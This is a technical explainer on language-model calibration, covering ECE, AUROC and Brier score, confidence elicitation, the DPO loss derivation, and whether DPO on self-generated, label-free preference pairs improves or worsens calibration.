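# Calibrating language models with direct preference optimisation on self-generated pairs, without correctness labels

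## What calibration means and how direct preference optimisation works

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A language model is a program that continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually build one in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text and becomes a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, but tends to leave it overconfident.

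Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a post-training method that trains a model on preference pairs, each made of two outputs for one prompt, with one marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some researchers now use DPO to repair calibration, building the pairs from the model's own outputs without correctness labels (outside information on which answers are right). This is practical because answer keys cost money and many questions don't have one. But calibration is a relation between confidence and correctness, and this kind of training uses no direct information about correctness.

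### Calibration and its measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

If a model is calibrated, a hundred answers at 80% confidence should include eighty right ones. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single wrong answer at 80% confidence is not evidence of poor calibration. It is also separate from accuracy. A weak model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

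Suppose three models give the same ten answers to the same ten questions and differ only in their confidence.

| Answer | Right? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | no | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | yes | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 7 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
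| 9 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

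$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

For Model A, answers 1 to 5 form one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, a gap of 0.15. Answers 6 to 10 form another, with confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.20, a gap of 0.65. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.40.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking would give 0.50. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairings. In Model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 16 of them, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Model B has the same AUROC because its confidences are in the same order,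 although their values differ. Model A ranks its answers well but is badly miscalibrated, and AUROC does not measure calibration.

Model C has the opposite fault. Its ECE is perfect, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can drive its ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence, and that ECE depends on the choice of bins. For example, if we swap Model B's confidence scores, so that the group of mostly right answers gets 20% and the group of mostly wrong answers gets 80%, ECE with two bins is 0.60. With all ten answers in a single bin, it drops to zero because the errors cancel.

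The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with correctness counted as 1 or 0, so it needs no bins. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one, so Model A's five confident errors make its score much worse. B has the best score, C the second best and A the worst, which is the order most users would want.

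It has a further property that matters for training. Suppose an answer has a true probability $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero only when $p = q$. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Plain absolute error is not proper. If $q$ is 0.7, an honest report of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is proper. The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is larger for answers that could go either way, so two equally well-calibrated models can have different Brier scores.

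Model A is invented, but real models resemble it. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models on seven tasks. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Google's small Gemma 3 4B was right 53% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411. Averaged over the seven tasks, the five models had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 and ECEs between 0.11 and 0.26. A user could sort such a model's answers by confidence and find many of the errors among the lowest-ranked, but could not treat a confidence score as the probability that an answer is right.

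### Stated confidence, internal confidence and self-consistency

All these measures take a confidence figure as given, and there are several ways to get one out of a language model.

Stated confidence, often called verbalised confidence, is the confidence a model writes in its output when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 is certainty and 25 is a blind guess among four options. This method works even with commercial models whose token probabilities outsiders cannot inspect.

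Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to its answer tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers usually average the token probabilities instead. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which here is 0.60, and *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary mean, 0.65. In multiple-choice tasks, Xie and colleagues divide an answer's probability by the total probability of the permitted answers. If the letter B gets 0.3 and the four letters together get 0.5, the confidence in B is 0.6. For longer answers, they have the model generate its answer, append the question of whether that answer is correct, and divide the probability of "Yes" as the next token by the combined probability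 of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

Self-consistency estimates confidence by sampling the model several times on the same question and counting how often the answers agree. It doesn't require asking the model how confident it is or having access to its probabilities. If seven of ten samples name the Loire as the longest river in France, self-consistency for "the Loire" is 0.7. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, so that "the Loire" and "it's the River Loire" count as the same answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew ten samples per question and had another language model judge which ones were equivalent.

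Calibration results depend on which kind of confidence is measured. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues measured the calibration of several kinds of confidence in one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.17 for average token probability, 0.18 for stated confidence, and 0.25 for the model's probability that its own answer was true. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figures were 0.45, 0.27 and 0.44. Anyone claiming that a method improves calibration therefore has to specify which kind of confidence they mean.

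### Why calibration needs repair after post-training

As Xie and colleagues explain, pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it minimises the logarithmic score on the next token, and that score is proper. If one continuation follows a phrase 70% of the time in the training text, the model scores best by giving it a probability of 70%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target outputs, uses the same loss and has the same tendency when its targets represent the task well.

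Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 70% of the time and another does so 30% of the time. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions earns 0.58 on average, while a model that always gives the better one earns 0.70. Training pushes the model towards the second policy, so its internal confidence in the better answer climbs towards 100% even though that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

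Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. ECE of internal confidence rose in every pair, and for Llama 3.1 8B it went from 0.018 to 0.262. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3 8B. Part of both increases came from the post-trained models' lower accuracy (46% against 55% for Llama), which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence does not change, and part came from the chat format in which people use them. But in three comparisons without the chat format, the post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many high-confidence errors as their base versions.

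Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 2, an open model with a published checkpoint from each stage of post-training. The model was worse calibrated than its base version after every stage they examined. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training models on mathematics with automatically checked rewards raises their confidence and worsens their overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers, which complicates using a model's self-assessment as a training signal.

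For a while, asking models to state their confidence seemed to get around the problem. In 2023 Tian and colleagues tested models trained with human feedback, including that year's ChatGPT and GPT-4, and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than self-consistency, which they used to estimate the models' hidden probabilities. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.140 with self-consistency to 0.068 with stated confidence, and to 0.050 when the prompt asked for two guesses with a probability for each. (They describe their ECE as using squared gaps, so these figures are not directly comparable with those above.) But on science exam questions, Claude 1 had a higher error with a single stated figure (0.265) than with self-consistency (0.216). The study involved no training, but it gave later researchers a reason to measure stated confidence and then to train it.

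Models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished questions to fifteen models, most of them from the previous generation or two. Five had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence. The scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was if anything underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On a small chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% stated confidence and was right 97% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but averaged 89% confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% and was right 84% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families.

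Overconfidence is common but not inevitable. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers does not produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately.

Temperature scaling is the standard low-compute way to improve calibration. Guo and colleagues divide a model's raw scores for the candidate answers by a single number $T$ before converting them into probabilities, so a $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence in the top answer. They choose $T$ by minimising the logarithmic score on a validation set with known answers. Scaling keeps the candidates in the same order, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it cut the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA from 0.17 to 0.02. However, it needs correctness labels and doesn't change the confidence a model writes in its text.

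### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two outputs, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call the chosen output $y_w$ and the rejected output $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where the preferences come from. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one output being preferred depends on the difference between the two rewards:

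$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the first output a 73% chance of winning. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it began. Written as a formula, the trained model $\pi$ should maximise

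$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to it.

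Rafailov and colleagues' derivation gets rid of the reward model in a few lines. The objective has a known exact solution, in which each output keeps its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

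$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs because they answer the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of the language model alone. Let $\rho_w$ be the probability that the model in training gives the chosen output, divided by the probability that the starting model gives it, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected output. Training then consists of making the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

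$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big).$$

No separate reward model is left, and no reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose the starting model gives the chosen output a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.30. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training then swaps the two probabilities, to 0.30 and 0.20. The chosen output's ratio is now 1.5 and the rejected output's is 0.667, and the difference between their logarithms is 0.811. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.811)$, or 0.368. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is $-\log \sigma(0.081)$, or 0.653, which is only slightly lower than before training.

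When $\beta$ is small, a pair continues to influence training strongly until the odds between its two outputs have shifted a long way. For the formula to assign this preference a probability of 90% at $\beta = 0.1$, the odds would have to shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order relative to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

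The formula uses only ratios, so the loss in the example would be the same at probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. This is one reason to doubt that DPO can set a level of confidence. Huang and colleagues followed a Llama model through successive stages of post-training and attribute part of the growth in confident errors to preference optimisation, which widened the gap between the top token and the alternatives. Whether DPO harms or improves calibration must therefore depend on what the pairs contain.

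### Choosing between two outputs without an answer key

Rafailov and colleagues outline direct preference optimisation as follows. For every prompt, one samples two completions from the starting model, and people then mark the better one. Label-free calibration samples completions in the same way but doesn't use people to judge them, or at least doesn't use any judge who knows the answer.

For many purposes the judge's task is easy. Someone who reads two summaries of an article, for example, can say which is clearer. Confidence is harder to judge. The outputs "The Loire, 95% sure" and "The Loire, 55% sure" are both fluent and give the same answer, so a reader who does not know French geography has no basis for preferring either. With an answer key, the judge could favour high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. Even without one, the DPO loss requires one output to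 be marked as chosen and the other as rejected, with no option for "unknown".

Without an answer key, a researcher needs another signal to decide which output to prefer, and most of the candidates are quantities described above. If seven of ten samples agree on the Loire, the researcher might mark the majority answer as chosen, or might compare two outputs with the same answer and prefer the one whose stated confidence is closer to 70%. Internal confidence can also serve as the signal. DPO uses the resulting preferences in the same way whether or not they are correct. If the two outputs were swapped in the formula, training would run just as smoothly towards the opposite preference, so the model learns from the signal's errors too.

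## The case for ranking a model's own answers by its own confidence

One way to build pairs without an answer key is to pair two different answers from the model and prefer the one it is more confident in. In the Loire example, a sample with the majority answer becomes the chosen output, and a sample with a rarer answer, such as "the Seine", becomes the rejected one. DPO then makes the Loire more probable. This training changes how often the model gives each answer, and therefore its self-consistency and internal confidence. It does not act directly on stated confidence, because neither output contains a confidence figure.

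### Why agreement can replace an answer key

The argument depends on a model's wrong answers differing from one another. An arithmetic problem has one right result and many possible wrong ones, and two samples that slip at different steps will usually end in different numbers. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for trusting the most common answer. Even if a model is right in only 40% of its samples, the right answer can still be the most common one, provided the other 60% are spread across many different wrong answers.

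If a question has only two possible answers, all wrong samples give the same answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the majority answer among many samples is then right only if each sample is right more than half the time. With nine samples, the majority is right 73% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, and 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

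On reasoning problems, agreement among a model's sampled answers is strongly linked to correctness. Prasad and colleagues measured the link with Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. With eight samples per question, it was 0.80 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 0.68 on MATH (competition problems) and 0.92 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The correlation was too weak with two samples (0.39 on GSM8K) and slightly stronger with sixteen than with eight (0.89). *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) even calls calibration "built-in" to self-consistency.

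Other ways of building preference pairs can make a model less accurate. Ordinary preference data often favours fluent, confident answers whether or not they are true. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found that standard DPO on such data raised the rate of hallucinated answers in five of seven models. Better-informed text from outside the model can also reduce accuracy. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with access to retrieved documents over its own. The share of correct facts in its biographies fell from 39% to 24%, probably because the model learned to assert things it did not know. When both sides of each pair came from the model itself, the share rose from 39% to 42%. A fact-checker ranked those pairs, so the result supports using a model's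 own outputs but does not test ranking them by the model's confidence.

A ranking signal doesn't have to be right every time. Models do repeat some errors consistently. On the hard science questions of GPQA, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that gpt-4.1's majority answer was right only 52% of the time when at least 80% of samples agreed. But if the more popular answer is right more often than the less popular one, most pairs with one right and one wrong answer will rank the right one higher.

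### Scoring a biography claim by claim

Long answers have no final result to vote on. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, found a way around this in the same year as their work on stated confidence. The models are long out of date, but later methods still follow most of the steps:

1. Llama 1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people. It also wrote six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions.
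2. GPT-3.5 split each text into atomic claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
3. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question. The wording matters, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might get "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would look like doubt about the instrument. "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this.
4. Llama 1 answered each question 20 times.
5. A simple rule grouped answers that used the same words, and the share of answers in the largest group became the claim's score.
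6. The average over all claims became the text's score. In every pair of texts for one prompt, the text with the higher score became the chosen output.

Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set produced at most 13,320 pairs. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled texts and then applied DPO.

The fifth step measures how much the resampled answers agree with each other, without checking whether they agree with the claim. If a biography says that Ma was born in 1951 and 18 of the 20 answers say 1955, the claim still scores 0.9. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) criticise the method for this in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. The score favours texts on matters the model is sure about, even where the text contradicts the model's usual answer.

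Tian and colleagues compared this with a variant that used the same texts and training but based its preferences on Wikipedia. A fact-checking model compared each claim in a text with Wikipedia, and the text's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The table gives the percentage of claims in the trained models' texts that were correct. The last column is the improvement from confidence-based preferences divided by the improvement from Wikipedia-based ones.

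| Model and task | Before DPO | Pairs ranked by confidence | Pairs ranked by Wikipedia | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 56.8 | 78.3 | 81.2 | 88% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 70.1 | 84.6 | 89.5 | 75% |
| Llama 1, medical answers | 63.0 | 64.2 | 70.7 | 16% |
| Llama 2, medical answers | 63.5 | 70.4 | 78.3 | 47% |

Ranking answers by the model's own confidence worked nearly as well as ranking them against Wikipedia for biographies. It worked much less well for medical answers, where Llama 1 made slightly more errors per answer after training than before (6.9 against 6.3). The percentages also don't reflect a loss of content. Training on confidence-ranked pairs cut Llama 1's errors per biography from 12.2 to 2.9, but it also cut the number of correct facts from 13.8 to 10.6, whereas training on Wikipedia-ranked pairs raised that number to 14.8.

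The comparison favours the Wikipedia variant, because the tool that counted correct facts had also ranked the Wikipedia pairs. Human raters confirmed that the Wikipedia variant had improved, but Tian and colleagues report no human ratings for the confidence variant. Llama 1 supplied the texts and the confidence scores in every experiment, so only the Llama 1 results come from a model trained on its own confidence. The method also relied on GPT-3.5 to produce claims and questions, though not to judge whether the claims were true. In a separate test of design choices, a version that instead resampled the names in a text reached 69% on biographies, compared with 84% for the version that used GPT-3.5.

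### Voting on final answers

Mathematics is easier, because each solution ends in an answer that a program can extract and count. Prasad and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and scored each by how many of the eight had the same final answer. They used a solution with the highest score as the chosen output and one with the lowest score as the rejected output. They then added two safeguards.

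They dropped any problem where the leading answer got less than half the votes. On MATH, a threshold of 10% kept 6,700 pairs, but the chosen answers were right only 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. A threshold of 70% widened that gap to 68 points and left about 700 pairs. The trained model did best at 50%, which gave 1,800 pairs and a gap of 57 points.

They also weighted each pair's loss by its vote margin. A pair with seven votes against one has a weight of (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75, a pair with five against three has a weight of 0.25, and a tied pair has a weight of zero. With equal weights, accuracy after the first round was 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 points lower on MATH. Another term in the loss, with the same weight, raises the probability of the chosen solution, as SFT would.

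After training, the new model voted on the same problems again and on thousands of new model-written ones, and a second round of training followed. The comparison method used gold answers (answers from the dataset's key) to build its pairs, with a correct solution as the chosen output and a wrong one as the rejected output. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after two rounds, with one answer per problem.

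| Model and test | Before | Votes only | Gold answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 41.2 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 14.5 | 19.7 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 43.1 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 15.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 |

Training on votes scored within 1.3 points of training on gold answers in every comparison, and once scored higher. This is the strongest evidence for the approach, although the two methods did not train on the same problems. Only the voting method could use the model-written problems, which had no gold answers. The voting runs also used some labels, since Prasad and colleagues chose the vote threshold and the final checkpoints by accuracy on a development set with known answers.

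On ZebraLogic, two rounds of training raised the share of puzzles Llama 3 8B solved from 11.6% to 18.1%, just above the 17.2% solved by the much larger Llama 3 70B. The benchmark has no training set, so the model trained on the test puzzles without their solutions.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended both methods in several ways. *CALM* (2025) has a model answer each question in several languages and takes the most common answer across them. It uses explanations that lead to that answer as the chosen outputs, translating them where necessary into the language of the rejected ones.

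Chen and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 from the scoring of long answers. They sample 30 responses, treat each sentence as a claim and group sentences of similar meaning with a small embedding model. A sentence adds a point to its response's score if the same claim appears in at least one other place, and subtracts a point if not. Building the pairs took 3.3 seconds per question, compared with 1,376 seconds for a pipeline in which GPT-4 extracts and verifies the claims. Across two fact-checking benchmarks and two models, the method beat a baseline trained with fact-checked labels in three of four cases, and its average lead over all four was 1.95 points. For one model, Phi-3, part of the gain came with shorter answers, which contained about a fifth to a quarter fewer claims. Models trained with DPO easily learn to exploit length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which ranks responses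 with an outside fact-checker, reports that its DPO model also learned to write much shorter answers.

Much of the recent work keeps the vote but replaces DPO with reinforcement learning, rewarding samples that match the majority. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) refines the vote so that a correct minority can sometimes win. It links high-confidence samples that have the same answer and similar reasoning, then looks for the most cohesive group. Over 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain majority voting.

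### Agreement can rise without accuracy

All these methods aim at better answers. Calibration is a different goal, and the same training can damage it.

If a model's majority answer gets 70% of the samples on each of 100 questions and is right on 70 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated when self-consistency is the measure of confidence. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. Pairs built by voting always use the majority answer as the chosen output, even on the 30 questions where it is wrong. Suppose that training on these pairs raises the majority answer's share of the samples to 95% on every question and changes none of the majority answers. Accuracy is still 70%, but confidence is now 95%, so ECE rises to 0.25 and the Brier score worsens to 0.27. Someone who asked one of these questions twice would now get two different answers about 10% of the time, down from at least 42% before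 training, and would largely lose a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

Yet the model has also improved. A single sampled answer used to be right between 49% and 58% of the time, depending on how often the minority answers were right, and is now right between 66.5% and 68% of the time. A paper that reported only single-answer accuracy would record a large and real gain.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this drift for reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward. They start from the same objective as DPO. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the samples and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0, the best policy gives it the share

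$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, one round raises the majority answer's share from 70% to 94.5%. If the updated model becomes the new starting point, the next round raises the share to 99.2%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. He et al. prove that the share tends to 100%, provided the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share.

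In one study, a small Qwen3 model trained on majority votes at first matched or beat one trained on known answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed this decline, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The same study included training runs on 25 single problems, with a reward for confident outputs. The model's top answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already had.

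DPO shows signs of the same drift. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, the leading answer's share of the votes grew with every round. Between the first and second rounds, the accuracy of Llama 3's single answers on MATH rose from 17.4% to 19.7%, but the accuracy of its eight-sample vote fell from 25.7% to 24.6%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a second round raised Phi-3's consistency score from 1.27 to 2.30 while the share of correct facts in its biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, which they attribute to overfitting.

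None of these studies reports the ECE of its trained models, but van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) do in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. They generated ten reasoning paths per question and ranked them by internal confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 indicate much more confidence than 0.4 and 0.35. They then trained on the ranked pairs either with DPO or with the older method of a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The table gives the ECE of internal confidence before and after training.

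| Model and test | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 0.208 | 0.251 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.429 | 0.382 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 0.122 | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 0.161 | 0.188 | 0.051 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 0.251 | 0.309 | 0.196 |

DPO made calibration worse in five of six comparisons. For Phi-2, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.8%, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose. DPO lowered accuracy in all four arithmetic comparisons, so they don't cleanly show what happens when agreement rises and accuracy stays the same.

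### Replies

In the PPO results, which came from the same kind of ranked pairs, ECE fell in four of the six comparisons and rose only slightly in the other two. Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that self-ranked pairs can improve calibration and that PPO uses them better than DPO does. Their results count against the view that such pairs always harm calibration. But the paper doesn't establish why the two methods differ, and the improvement with PPO doesn't extend to DPO.

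Another reply is that agreement often rises because the model has become more accurate. If the majority answer in the example had gone from being right 70% of the time to 95%, a 95% share would be perfectly calibrated. On GSM8K, single-answer accuracy rose by more than 20 points, so much of the added agreement may well have been justified. The harm depends on whether confidence rises faster than accuracy, and the later rounds described above suggest that it eventually does.

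Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a more fundamental defence. They compared the parameter updates from majority-vote rewards with those from gold answers, using the same samples. In five models the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. This happens because a training step adds up contributions from many prompts, and a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. Errors specific to single prompts point in different directions and cancel. On 76 prompts where the majority was wrong, the combined update still favoured the right answer in 82% of cases. Randomly flipping 30% of the gold labels left the update's direction intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it, so the defence fails where many prompts share an error.

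This result addresses the concern about wrong votes better than the concern about calibration. Training on gold answers still produced more accurate majority answers, while training on votes mainly made single samples more consistent. Even if the two methods performed identically, the model would not necessarily be calibrated, because training on gold answers also tends to make models overconfident. The study also used reinforcement learning, and DPO on a fixed set of pairs may behave differently.

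Another option is to accept the damage to calibration and repair it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two models revise their own answers over several rounds, mostly by prompting. ECE tended to rise with each round, and recalibrating after every round with a form of temperature scaling kept it lowest. That may be enough for someone who wants good answers and has a few labelled questions to spare, but it requires labels. Even *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models on self-consistency in a broad sense, makes an exception for calibration, because calibration needs correctness scores that a model cannot compute and that have to come from an outside source of truth.

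## The case for keeping the answer and correcting the stated confidence

A researcher can build each pair from the same answer stated with two different confidence levels, rather than from two different answers. For example, the chosen output might be "the Loire, 62% sure" and the rejected one "the Loire, 95% sure". Because both outputs give the same answer, the pair does not directly train the model to repeat its majority answer more often.

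### What a shared answer removes from the loss

If the model writes its answer $a$ first and its confidence $c$ second, the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$\pi(a, c \mid x) = \pi(a \mid x)\;\pi(c \mid x, a).$$

The DPO loss depends on the difference between $\log \rho_w$ and $\log \rho_l$, which compare each output's probability with its probability under the starting model. When both outputs contain the same answer, the answer adds the same amount to each logarithm and cancels:

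$$\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l = \log \frac{\pi(c_w \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_w \mid x, a)} - \log \frac{\pi(c_l \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_l \mid x, a)}.$$

Suppose the starting model answers "the Loire" with a probability of 0.70, and then writes "95%" in 60% of cases and "62%" in 5%. The two complete outputs have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.035. If an update halved the probability of "the Loire", both outputs would have half their starting probability, so both ratios would be 0.5 and the loss would stay at 0.693. The loss falls only if "62%" becomes more likely relative to "95%" after that answer.

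Preference pairs with different answers don't separate the choice of answer from the stated confidence. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) trained a model with ordinary DPO on pairs in which the chosen response was correct, then had the model check its own work. Accuracy improved, but the share of its own errors that the model flagged fell from 67.8% to about 45%. One explanation in the paper is that learning to prefer some answers over others also made the model more confident in general.

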